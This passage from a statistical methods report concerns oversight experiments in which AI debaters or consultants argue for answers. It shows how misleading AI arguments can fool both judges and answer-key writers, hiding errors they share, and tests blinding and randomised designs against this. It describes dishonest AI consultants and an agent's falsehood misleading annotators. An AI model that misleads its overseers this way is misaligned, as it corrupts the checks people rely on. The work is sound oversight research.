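The limits above allow for the worst possible dependence, whereas a sensitivity analysis covers only plausible values of *c*. The table shows one for the agreement rates in the three-rater example. The second column uses only the judge and the key and takes *e* = 0.90 as known. The other columns use all three raters and estimate every accuracy.

| Assumed *c* | Judge, with *e* known | Judge, three raters | Exposed key writer | Blind rater |
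|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 82.5% | 81.2% | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| 0.02 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.05 | 72.5% | 76.0% | 84.6% | 78.9% |

Every row fits the data perfectly, so the range has to be chosen using other evidence. The medical experiments on wrong AI suggestions gave values from about zero to 0.046, which would put the three-rater estimate for the judge between roughly 76% and 82%. When two protocols are scored against one key, a difference in covariance half the size of the raw lead could explain the whole result.

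Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, take a similar approach to estimating how often an AI agent succeeds when three AI judges mark its work. They insist that the limit on dependence must come from human checks, separate experiments or a range chosen in advance, not from the same three judges' answers. In their example, the true success rate was 52.5%, and the model that treats the judges as independent gave 50.2%. Allowing for the full dependence in the simulation widened this to a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. If no outside evidence justifies a limit, they advise publishing the whole sensitivity curve and not ranking the agents.

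#### Prior distributions

A Bayesian analysis replaces the range with a prior distribution on *c*, which weights some values more than others. The estimate is an average over the rows of a table like the one above. All the rows fit the data equally well, so their weights come from the priors on *c* and the accuracies.

Analysts should therefore work out what a prior implies before using it. Cerullo and colleagues criticise Keddie and colleagues on this point. Keddie and colleagues' prior on the strength of the random effect implied correlations between tests with a median of 0.23 and a 95% range from 0 to 0.82, and they did not explain why this was appropriate. If those were correlations between the hidden scores of the usual judge and key writer, the median would correspond to a *c* of about 0.013 and the top of the range to about 0.06. An analyst who used this prior to express ignorance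 would be favouring a fairly small covariance.

A prior is most useful when there is evidence to base it on, and researchers may know more about a blind rater's accuracy than about *c*. Suppose earlier work has shown that the blind rater is right 75% of the time. The blind rater agrees with the judge on 65% of questions, so 2*j* − 1 = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and the judge's accuracy is 80%. The same calculation gives 90% for the key writer, and the agreement between the judge and the key writer then gives *c* = 0.02. If the blind rater's accuracy is known only to lie between 72% and 78%, the judge's lies between about 77% and 84%. These estimates still require the blind rater's errors to be independent of the judge's and the key writer's.

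### Verifying some of the answers

Researchers can avoid modelling the dependence if they can establish the truth for a random sample of questions. If they do this for 100 of 1,000 questions, the judge's accuracy on those 100 has a standard error of 4 points. They can get a more precise estimate by using the sample only to estimate the gap between raw agreement and true accuracy, then adjusting the raw agreement on all 1,000 questions by that gap. In the running example, this lowers the standard error to about 3.2 points, as if they had verified 150 questions.

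The sample also shows how often the judge and the key are wrong together, which gives *c* directly. But shared errors are rare, so measuring them takes more verified questions. With 100, the standard error of *c* is about 0.015, nearly as large as the covariance of 0.02 the researchers want to detect. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 950.

Questions do not all need the same chance of being sampled. Ameur and colleagues describe a method in which people check each item with a known probability and the analyst weights the checked items to compensate. An oversight team could verify half of the questions where judge and key disagree and a tenth of those where they agree, then count each checked disagreement twice and each checked agreement ten times. This concentrates effort on the disagreements while still checking some agreements for shared errors.

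In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as dependence increased. With human checks on a random 10% of items, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. They recommend using such checks by default whenever there is money for them, and using the panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis.

Reliably verified answers are hard to find. Egami and Shin note that methods of this kind need no assumptions about the AI's errors but require high-quality labels, which can be expensive or unobtainable. Experts who read the same transcripts cannot supply these labels, because their errors may be the ones the team is trying to measure. If only easy questions can be settled beyond doubt, the team can learn little from the verified sample about hard ones, where misleading arguments may do the most damage.

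## Keeping key writers blind to the arguments

Researchers who cannot measure shared errors may be able to prevent them by keeping the transcripts away from the people who write the key. The argument for this separation has four premises:

1. An experiment counts a judge's wrong answer as right whenever the key contains the same wrong answer.
2. Reading a transcript changes some key writers' answers, and some of those changes are for the worse.
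3. The transcripts that mislead key writers tend to mislead judges too.
4. Agreement rates do not show how many errors the two groups share, so an analyst cannot subtract those errors afterwards.

If all four hold, a team should get its key from experts who have not read the transcripts.

The easiest premise to doubt is that the same transcripts mislead both key writers and overseers. Exposure does little harm if key writers resemble the most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, who were unaffected by false alarms. But a team rarely knows in advance whether its writers are like this, and it can't tell from a key written after exposure whether they resisted the bad arguments.

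The most serious objection is that the argument also assumes blind experts can answer the questions. If they do much worse without the AI's arguments, keeping them blind trades a key whose errors correlate with the overseers' for an inaccurate one.

### Blinding in diagnostic research

In medicine, review bias occurs when someone interpreting one test already knows the result of another and reads an ambiguous case to agree with it. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)*, a guideline for orthopaedic studies, therefore asks authors to state whether the people interpreting the reference standard were blind to the AI's output. Incorporation bias, described earlier, goes further, because the test's result is part of the reference standard.

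Both problems are common. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included an older test that researchers often compare with this one. Only two of the 18 reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the other.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Item 13b covers whether clinical information and index test results were available to the people who assessed the reference standard, and item 15 covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the list to AI systems. It keeps both items and adds one on who annotated the data and how.

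These are rules about reporting, so a study can comply by admitting that its experts saw the AI's output. Reviewers of diagnostic studies use a tool called QUADAS to judge whether this makes the results unreliable. The 2011 version, QUADAS-2, includes a question about whether experts interpreted the reference standard without knowing the index test's results. The current version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using it first describe the ideal accuracy trial for their question, and later assess each study for bias in its participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

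An oversight team has to hide the debate transcript from the key writer, as well as the judge's verdict. Hiding the verdict, which corresponds to the index test's result, stops the key writer from copying it, but a key writer who has read the debate can still make the same mistakes as the judge. The transcript is closer to the "clinical information" in item 13b, which a doctor may have good reasons to want.

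### How much missing blinding matters

Bossuyt and colleagues cite *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, a 1999 analysis by Lijmer, Mol and colleagues that estimated the effects of several design flaws by comparing studies with and without them. The analysis used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in a sick person divided by the odds in a healthy one. This ratio was 1.3 times as high (95% interval 1.0 to 1.9) in studies where experts knew the test's result when they interpreted the reference standard.

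A test with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. Multiplying this by 1.3 gives 20.8, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 82%. The top of the interval corresponds to about 85%. The typical effect is therefore roughly two percentage points. A covariance of 0.01 would add the same amount to raw agreement if exposure did not change the key's accuracy.

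This evidence is only a loose guide to debates. The unblinded studies may have differed from the others in further ways, and the interval just includes no effect. Many medical reference standards also leave less room for persuasion than an expert's opinion of an argument. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that knowing the other result can distort a reading more when the reading depends on subjective judgment.

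### Steps for writing a blind key

The safest course is to finish the key before generating any transcripts and not change it afterward, so that its writers cannot have read the arguments. The drawback is that any mistakes in the key go uncorrected. The team also cannot write a key in advance when the AI produces the work that needs marking, such as a proof or a research plan, but experts can still mark that work before another model argues about it.

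Key writers should work from the original papers, data or code instead of an AI-written summary, which may omit the same fact as the debate. Even a mechanical summary can omit an important fact. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested AI customer-service agents and had a second AI model check their actions. The checker saw a digest with only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation the order status came at character 950, so the checker rejected a valid request. Im found the same kind of cut in the material prepared for human annotators and fixed it before they started. However, an expert reading a long original document may miss a passage that a good debater would have quoted.

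If experts are going to see the AI's output, they should commit to an answer first. In the software that Baltay and colleagues built for their X-ray study, students marked the features they could see, chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The program then revealed the AI's prediction and let them revise their answers. Comparing the two answers isolates the effect of seeing the prediction, because the same student is looking at the same image moments later.

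People who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer. Baltay and colleagues planned to check for this by comparing the students' first answers with their answers in the session without AI. A team could also pay experts for the accuracy of their blind answers, or show the transcript to only a random half of the experts.

The records should keep both the blind answer and the revised one. *EduPanel* had its experts score each video blind first, so readers can compare the exposed key with a blind one. The two answers show how often the transcript changed an expert's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement. Suppose exposure fixes 120 answers in 1,000 and spoils 20, raising the key's accuracy from 85% to 95%. The records would show 140 changes, but not which of them were fixes.

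The disputed questions can go to a fresh expert who has read no transcripts and does not know where either answer came from. The team should pick these questions by comparing the experts' answers with each other, because using the judge's objections would bring back incorporation bias. The fresh expert should also get some undisputed questions. Even so, blind experts can all miss the same thing, as the 12 teachers did with the video on meiosis.

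### Two studies with blind annotators

Im's main experiment compared several ways of deciding whether an AI agent had handled a customer's request correctly. Two people labelled 120 conversations. They saw the company's policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not the automatic evaluators' verdicts or the benchmark's own answers.

The AI judge's verdicts on whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the blind labels in an estimated 58% of conversations, and nearly all its mistakes were passes that should have been fails. It passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. Annotators who had read these favourable verdicts first might have passed some of the 11 too.

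One annotator, Im, had designed the study, and the other was a colleague at the same company. They agreed on 84% of labels for handling the request but only 65% for following the policy. After meeting to clarify the criteria, they separately judged policy compliance again and agreed on 74% of labels. They then settled the remaining disagreements, in 62 conversations, by discussing them. A fresh expert settling these disagreements would have been less likely to repeat either annotator's mistakes.

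Im kept the original labels, so the effect of the discussions could be tested. Leaving out every label settled by discussion changed the evaluators' ranking on policy compliance but not on handling requests. Blinding also could not hide the agent's side of the conversation, because that was the work under evaluation. A polite falsehood from the agent could still have misled both the annotators and the AI judge.

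In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used blind labelling to check existing answer keys while comparing GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap AI judge that returns probabilities without explanation. From 990 items, they took all 163 that at least one judge got wrong according to the key, plus 20 that both got right. A team member labelled these 183 items without seeing the key or the judges' answers. The labeller could use reference works, calculators and code, but not AI assistants.

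On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers, there were 69 items where one of the two judges agreed with the answer key and the other didn't. The human agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of these and with JEV on one, and reached no decision on 11. On HaluEval, which asks whether evidence supports an answer, the key marked both judges wrong on 26 items, and the human found the key itself wrong on 24 of them. JEV led by 0.8 points on 240 HaluEval items under the original key, but trailed by 2.5 points once the human's labels replaced the key's wherever the human had made a clear decision.

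The main weakness is that Li and colleagues rechecked only 20 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the key, which would include any errors the judges shared with the key. None of the 20 proved wrong, though two were indecisive. But if one in ten of the 827 labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 12% of the time.

The team had also planned a second round of human labeling but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. An author settled the 39 items on which Claude and the first annotator disagreed. A human therefore decided every final label, but nobody would have rechecked an error that the annotator and Claude shared. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may fail in the same ways as the judges they were testing.

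#### Experts who consult AI privately

A ban on AI assistants is hard to enforce when experts work on their own computers. An expert who secretly asks a chatbot may receive the same falsehood that the debater used. In the earlier example of two related transcripts, where *r* = 0.6, the covariance *c* was 0.01. If experts consulted such a model on 30% of questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, *c* would be 0.003. This would add less than a point to the judge's corrected score, but the team would believe that *c* was zero. The true value could also be larger, because experts are most likely to seek help on the hardest questions.

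Supervised sessions on computers without internet access would prevent most blind experts from asking a model, but would add to the cost. A cheaper check is to include a few questions on which popular models make a distinctive mistake. If supposedly blind experts make the same mistake unusually often, some of them have probably asked a model.

### Accuracy against independence

An expert who reads good arguments may write a better answer key. A debater can find the decisive line in a long document or point out an assumption that the expert overlooked. In such cases, keeping experts blind to the arguments loses correct answers to avoid a bias that may be small.

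Take a judge who is 80% accurate. Blind experts write a key that is 85% accurate and shares no more errors with the judge than independence predicts. Experts who read the transcripts write a key that is 95% accurate, with *c* = 0.02. The analyst knows both keys' accuracies and uses the correction that assumes independence. The expected agreement rates are

blind key: *A* = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71,

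exposed key: *A* = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.81.

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Over *n* independent questions, the agreement rate has a variance of *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*. The correction divides the rate by 2*e* − 1, so the mean squared error of the corrected score is

*A*(1 − *A*) / (*n*(2*e* − 1)²) + (2*c* / (2*e* − 1))².

For the blind key this is 0.2059 / (0.49*n*) = 0.420/*n*. For the exposed key it is 0.1539 / (0.81*n*) + (0.04/0.90)² = 0.190/*n* + 0.00198. The two are equal when

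*n* = (0.4202 − 0.1900) / 0.001975 ≈ 117.

The blind key gives the better estimate only above about 117 questions. With fewer, its noise adds more error than the exposed key's bias. At 500 questions, the root-mean-square error is 2.9 points with the blind key and 4.9 with the exposed key, whose error cannot fall below 4.4 points however many questions are used. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, which is close to the number at which the two keys perform equally well.

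The crossing point depends heavily on *c*. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| *c* | Key errors the judge shares, of 50 in 1,000 | Corrected score, exposed key | Blind key is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 15 | 0.811 | 1,690 questions |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.822 | 436 questions |
| 0.02 | 30 | 0.844 | 117 questions |
| 0.03 | 40 | 0.867 | 55 questions |
| 0.04 | 50 | 0.889 | 33 questions |

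Halving *c* nearly quadruples the threshold, because the squared bias falls to a quarter. With *c* = 0.01, the value suggested by the 1999 medical estimate, many oversight experiments would be too small to benefit from a blind key.

The exposed key looks even better without the correction. Its raw score is 0.81, only one point too high, because the credit for shared errors nearly cancels the penalty for the key's other errors. The blind key's corrected score becomes more accurate than this raw score only above about 2,660 questions. The near-cancellation is luck, and with *c* = 0.04 the raw score would be five points too high. But it can't be off by more than five points, however dependent the errors are, because raw agreement never differs from true accuracy by more than the key's error rate. For the blind key, this limit is 15 points.

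The blind key's advantage also depends on the analyst knowing how accurate the key is. An analyst who assumed the key was 90% accurate would estimate the judge's accuracy at about 76%, and one who assumed 80% would estimate it at 85%. Either mistake would distort the estimate about as much as the bias from the exposed key.

For comparing protocols, the exposed key can be better at any sample size, because equal covariances cancel and leave only that key's smaller variance. This applies to differences in percentage points. Odds ratios were more biased in the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, even when errors were uncorrelated. The covariances also don't cancel when only one group of judges has read the transcripts.

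A team can avoid much of the dilemma by hiring more blind experts. Two experts, each 85% accurate, could answer every question, with a third deciding when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 25.5% of questions and the resulting key is 93.9% accurate. This method requires about 2.26 expert answers per question. The exposed key is better than this one only when there are fewer than about 22 questions.

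### Errors that blinding leaves in place

The calculation gave the blind key a covariance of zero, which is generous. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The judge is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, and the blind experts on 95% and 75%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but difficulty alone gives

*c* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.015.

The corrected score against the blind key is then 0.843, almost as wrong as the 0.844 from the exposed key. The blind key has less covariance, but the correction divides by 0.70 instead of 0.90, which magnifies the effect of that covariance. If the exposed key's total covariance is still 0.02, the crossing point rises from 117 questions to about 1,460. If difficulty also adds 0.0075 to the exposed key's covariance, the crossing point falls back to about 113. Hiring more experts also helps less here,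 because experts tend to fail on the same hard questions. A key from three experts would be about 92% accurate, with a covariance of 0.011.

Li and colleagues' results show that separate raters can agree strongly on which items are hard. JEV and GPT-6 did not read each other's answers. On the 2,332 items where JEV was completely certain, each judge matched the key about 98% of the time, and the two were right or wrong together on all but two items. On the 214 items where JEV was less than 60% confident, GPT-6's accuracy also fell, to 70%. Some of the shared misses were errors in the key, as the blind relabelling of HaluEval found. Two AI models may also have more in common than a human expert and a novice do.

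Rating each question's difficulty can remove part of this covariance, provided the rater has not seen the transcripts. In the example, errors are independent within the easy questions and within the hard ones. On the hard questions, the judge and the blind key agree 57.5% of the time. The key is 75% accurate on these questions, and correcting for that gives (0.575 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.65, the judge's true accuracy. However, the analyst now needs to know the key's accuracy at each level of difficulty, and it is least likely to be known for hard questions.

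### Questions no blind expert can answer

Some questions will be too hard for any blind expert to answer. The key should mark these answers as unknown, because a forced guess would hide the fact that the experts couldn't answer. Of Li and colleagues' 183 final labels, for example, 36 were indecisive.

Dropping the questions that blind experts can't settle makes the experiment easier, and perhaps removes the ones on which arguments mislead people most. Reporting the judge's accuracy as a range keeps them in. Suppose blind experts settle 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is right on 640 of those. The judge's accuracy over all 1,000 is then between 64%, if the judge is wrong on the other 200, and 84%, if the judge is right on them.

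A team can sometimes find the right answer in other ways. If the question is how an experiment will turn out, the team can wait for the result. Experts may be able to check each step of a long argument even if they could not have produced the whole. The team can also insert a flaw into sound work, so that it knows the right answer without asking an expert. However, judges who learn to find artificial flaws may still miss natural ones.

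If none of these is possible, the team can only use experts who have read the arguments. It should describe the score as agreement with AI-assisted experts and show how the judge's estimated accuracy changes over a range of values for *c*. The five-point guarantee isn't reassuring here because the team can't establish that the key is 95% accurate. Doing so would take a trustworthy answer from someone who had not read the arguments, and nobody can give one on these questions.

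## Randomising who reads which transcript

A team whose key writers have to read AI arguments can still measure part of the covariance this creates. The team generates at least two transcripts independently for each question, then tosses a coin for each pair of one judge and one key writer to decide whether they read the same transcript or different ones. If the pairs who shared a transcript agree more often, the sharing caused the extra agreement.

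### Why the true answers are not needed

The coin decides only whether the other reader sees the same text. A judge gets a randomly chosen transcript either way, so judges have the same average accuracy *j* in both groups. Key writers likewise have the same average accuracy *e*. The agreement rates are therefore

*A*(same) = *ej* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *j*) + 2*c*(same),

*A*(different) = *ej* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *j*) + 2*c*(different),

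and subtracting gives

*A*(same) − *A*(different) = 2(*c*(same) − *c*(different)).

Readers of the same transcript agree more often than readers of different transcripts, and half the difference between the two agreement rates is the covariance of their errors. The readers' accuracies cancel in the subtraction, so this estimate doesn't require knowing any true answers. In the running example, one transcript in five is misleading. If misleading transcripts occur at random, readers of the same transcript agree on 78% of questions and readers of different transcripts on 74%. Half the difference is 0.02, which matches the covariance calculated earlier.

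A shared input can raise agreement without changing average behaviour. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), each agent in a group of four had to make a random choice with a probability of one third, without communicating. Putting the same random identifier in all four prompts left the average rate unchanged, but it made 91% of groups unanimous for one model and 88% for another, compared with the 19% and 22% expected if the agents had chosen independently.

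The different-transcript group is also useful for scoring. A key writer who reads another transcript still gets help from AI arguments, so the key is just as accurate but shares fewer of the judge's errors. In the running example, the usual correction turns 0.74 into 0.80, the judge's true accuracy.

### What the comparison assumes

The same process must generate both transcripts independently. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* picked the most persuasive of several drafts. A team that does the same needs a new batch of drafts for each transcript, because the best and second-best drafts from one batch are not independent.

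The order of the answers needs to be assigned the same way in both groups. Suppose readers tend to favour the first answer listed. If readers of the same transcript also saw the answers in the same order, while the others often did not, this habit would raise agreement only in the first group and look like persuasion. The debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* never referred to answers by position, so the team could swap the order without rerunning the debate. Setting the order by a separate coin toss for each reader would then remove the problem.

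Transcripts written in advance are safer than live debates, because a judge's questions shape a live debate and a key writer who reads it later may pick up the judge's doubts as well as the debaters' arguments. Giving up live questions may not reduce judges' accuracy much, since human judges in the same study were equally accurate with and without them.

Each reader should answer alone and see only one transcript per question. The formula also works only for questions with two possible answers. The effect of shared schooling cancels out as long as it correlates readers' errors equally in both groups.

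### How many readers it takes

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*A*₁(1 − *A*₁) + *A*₂(1 − *A*₂)] / (*A*₁ − *A*₂)².

Distinguishing agreement of 0.78 from 0.74 takes about 1,780 pairs per group. Distinguishing 0.84 from 0.74, which corresponds to a covariance of 0.05, takes about 260.

Running both conditions on every question is much more efficient. Two judges and two key writers answer each question. One judge and one key writer read the first transcript, and the other two read the second. Pairing each judge with each key writer then gives two pairs who read the same transcript and two who read different ones.

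If the two judges give the same answer, or the two key writers do, the shared and unshared pairs agree equally often, so the question adds nothing to the difference. Only questions on which the judges disagree with each other and so do the key writers are informative. On those, each key writer agrees either with the judge who read the same transcript or with the judge who read the other one.

In the running example, about 78 questions in 1,000 are informative. Key writers side with the judge who read the same transcript on 59 of them and with the other judge on 19. The difference is 40 in 1,000, the same 0.04 as before, but about 380 questions are enough for 80% power. That takes 760 answers from judges and 760 from key writers, compared with 3,560 from each in the unpaired design. For the strong effects that gave a covariance of 0.05, about 90 questions would be enough.

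### Falsehoods that every transcript repeats

The comparison misses errors shared by all of a model's transcripts. If the debater makes the same false claim every time, readers make the same mistake whether they read the same transcript or different ones, and the subtraction removes that mistake from the result.

As before, *r* is the probability that one transcript is misleading given that another on the same question is. The comparison measures *m*(1 − *r*)Δ*j*Δ*e*, which shrinks to zero as *r* approaches 1. When *r* = 0.6 and the true covariance is 0.02, the comparison gives an estimated covariance of 0.01, and the paired design needs about 1,300 questions to detect that estimated covariance.

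This may become a bigger problem as models improve. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of 80 questions ten times, and five AI judges scored the responses. The variance between responses to the same question was 0.27 for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, but the estimate was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If debaters become this consistent, comparing same and different transcripts could show no difference even if every transcript misleads both judges and key writers.

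General quality scores are an imperfect guide to persuasiveness. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, when GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of an argument, the drafts for wrong answers varied far more in persuasiveness than the drafts for right ones. Choosing the best draft each time would remove some of that variation.

#### Transcripts from another model

A third group, in which the two readers get transcripts from different models, reveals some of the repeated errors. The table assumes that the models are equally good and that *r* is 0.6 within a model and 0.3 between models.

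| What the judge and key writer read | *c* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same transcript | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Two transcripts from one model | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Transcripts from two models | 0.0025 | 0.745 |

The covariance due to the individual transcript is 0.01, half the drop from 0.78 to 0.76. The part due to one model's habits is 0.0075, half the drop from 0.76 to 0.745. The remaining 0.0025 comes from falsehoods that both models tend to repeat, but this design cannot separate it from the effect of hard questions.

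Each model should supply half of the transcripts in every group, so that average accuracy stays the same. Even then, when both readers see transcripts from the better model, both become more accurate. If judges are 10 points more accurate with one model's transcripts than with the other's, and key writers are 5 points more accurate, this adds half a point to the difference in agreement between the same-model and two-model groups. Models of similar ability are therefore preferable.

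#### Adding blind key writers

A blind key writer cannot repeat a falsehood from any transcript, so it is tempting to compare agreement with blind and exposed key writers and attribute the whole difference to shared errors. But reading the arguments also changes the key's accuracy. If *e*₀ and *c*₀ are the blind key's accuracy and covariance with the judge, the difference in agreement is

(*e* − *e*₀)(2*j* − 1) + 2(*c* − *c*₀).

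Suppose blind key writers are right 85% of the time, exposed writers are right 90% of the time, and the blind key's errors are independent of the judge's. The judge agrees with the blind key on 71% of questions and with the two-model key on 74.5%. The exposed writers' higher accuracy accounts for 3 points of the 3.5-point difference. Attributing the whole difference to shared errors would give a covariance of 0.0175, seven times the true value.

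Experiments with a no-AI group show that AI can change both people's accuracy and how similar their choices or errors are. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice made people's choices more alike and reduced their errors on tasks with objective answers. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help while diagnosing were more accurate than an unaided group and had fewer errors in common. The measure of common errors was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with AI help during diagnosis only. Measuring agreement alone could not have separated these effects.

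A group of unaided judges makes it possible to remove the accuracies. As in the three-rater formula, 2*A* − 1 is the product of the judge's 2*j* − 1 and the key's 2*e* − 1 when errors are independent. Three of the four combinations of aided or unaided judges with exposed or blind key writers therefore predict the fourth. If unaided judges are right 60% of the time, the expected agreement rates are:

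| | Blind key writer | Exposed key writer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Aided judge | 0.71 | predicted 0.74 |

The predicted value of 2*A* − 1 is 0.42 × 0.16 / 0.14 = 0.48, so *A* = 0.74. If aided judges and exposed key writers who share a transcript actually agree 78% of the time, the covariance is 0.02. This includes the effect of any falsehoods that the model always repeats.

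This estimate is fragile. If the unaided judges agreed with the blind key on 58% of questions instead of 57%, the prediction would fall to 0.71 and the estimated covariance would rise to 0.035. Hard questions would also correlate the errors in the other three combinations. The same-or-different comparison has neither weakness, so the four-way version is best used as a rough check for repeated falsehoods.

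### Separating questions, transcripts and readers

An experiment with many questions, transcripts and readers can estimate all their effects in one model. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides the framework. It divides the variation in ratings among sources called facets, such as the rater or the wording of the task. Two facets are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. A facet is nested within another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Here, readers are crossed with questions, and transcripts are nested within questions because each transcript was written for a single question.

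For a reader in either group, the model is

right = group average + question effect + transcript effect + reader effect + residual,

where "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every question has one effect on judges and another on key writers, as does every transcript. This allows experts to resist arguments that fool novices. It also keeps apart two influences that a single random effect for each question would merge. When the readers share a transcript,

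*c* = Cov(question effects) + Cov(transcript effects),

and when they read different ones, only the first term remains.

The model can estimate the covariance of the transcript effects without an answer key, using the readers' answers coded 1 for the first option and 0 for the second. On any one question, this coding either matches coding by correctness for both readers or reverses it for both, and reversing both leaves their covariance unchanged. The question effects do change, because they now include which answer is true, so estimating the influence of difficulty still requires an answer key.

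One transcript per question is not enough to separate the two effects, because a misleading quotation and a confusingly worded question would produce the same errors.

#### More questions or more transcripts?

In generalisability theory, a G-study estimates how much variation comes from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to plan a better experiment. For the running example, a D-study favours several transcripts per question, each read by one judge and one key writer.

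| Transcripts per question | Questions needed | Answers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 760 |
| 4 | 140 | 560 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |

These figures assume that misleading transcripts are equally likely on every question. If only some questions lend themselves to misleading arguments, a sample of 50 may be unrepresentative. The last row is still feasible. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* collected 953 human judgements on 47 questions in its test phase, although these covered four protocols and none came from experts writing a key.

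Using several models can help more than collecting more transcripts from one. Kishore (2026) illustrates this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated ratings of 120 written requests by English learners. Ratings from a single model and prompt had a generalizability coefficient of 0.74, where 1 would mean that other acceptable models and prompts rank the requests identically. Repeating the rating five times raised the coefficient only to 0.78, while using three models once each raised it to 0.87.

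In the same simulation, three models were too few to estimate how much models differ in severity, and the 95% interval for that variance ran from 0.02 to 4.14. A team that uses two or three debaters should therefore limit its conclusions to those debaters. Kishore also built in a preference for long responses that all the models shared. This preference counted as genuine signal and made the ratings look more reliable, and only a comparison with human ratings revealed it.

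### The consultant's assigned answer

Consultancy makes part of the covariance easier to measure, because the experimenter picks the consultant's answer at random and records it. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one, while experts are right 98% and 82% of the time. If half the consultants are honest, the assignment alone contributes

*c* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.014.

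Estimating the two differences doesn't require knowing which consultants were honest. Judges accept an honest consultant's answer 95% of the time and a dishonest one's 40% of the time, or 67.5% overall. Doubling the overall rate and subtracting one gives 0.35, the effect of the assignment on judges' accuracy. Experts accept the assigned answer 58% of the time, so the same calculation gives 0.16 for them.

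If the acceptance rate were below 50%, readers would be doing better with dishonest consultants than with honest ones. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4, as the consultant, argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. With an equal split between right and wrong answers, the judges would have accepted its answer about 44% of the time. If experts had responded as in the example above, the covariance from the assignment would have been about −0.005.

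The experimenter can also strengthen the comparison by giving the two readers consultants who argue for opposite answers. Each reader still gets an honest consultant half the time, so average accuracy does not change, but the covariance from the assignment becomes −0.014.

| Consultants' assigned answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.748 |
| Chosen independently | 0.720 |
| Always opposite | 0.692 |

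Comparing "same" with "opposite" doubles the difference. Detecting it takes about 1,000 pairs per group, compared with about 3,900 for "same" against "independent".

#### What the assignment leaves unexplained

Grouping sessions by whether the consultant was honest removes the 0.014 but may leave a larger covariance. Suppose dishonest consultants can make a plausible case on only half the questions. On those, judges are right 25% of the time and experts 66%. On the other half, the lies don't lower accuracy, so judges and experts remain at 95% and 98%. The averages are the same as before, but the total covariance is now 0.042. Of this, 0.028 remains after grouping, because in sessions with dishonest consultants the same false answers mislead both judges and experts.

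Holding both the question and the assigned answer fixed removes this too. Two transcripts that defend the same answer can still differ, since one consultant may find a persuasive quotation that another misses. The team can measure the effect of these differences by generating two transcripts for each answer, then comparing readers who see the same transcript with readers who see different transcripts for the same answer. This comparison doesn't measure the effects of difficulty, shared schooling or any falsehood the model uses whenever it defends that answer, because these are the same in both cases.

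### Experiments that used part of the design

Researchers have used most parts of this design, but apparently never together. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, every human judge read a newly generated transcript, as in the different-transcript group, even when several judged the same question under the same protocol. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, several judges could read the same debate, as in the same-transcript group.

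Majority votes improved on individual judges much more in the first study than in Carro and colleagues' study. Combining up to six judges' answers raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98% when the votes took confidence into account. Three judges with 88% accuracy and independent errors would reach 96% by simple majority. Shared transcripts would cause this difference between the studies, but the studies also differed in their questions, judges and starting accuracies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* leaves open whether its votes cancelled out judges' mistakes or debaters' weak arguments. Having some judges share a transcript would have helped to answer this.

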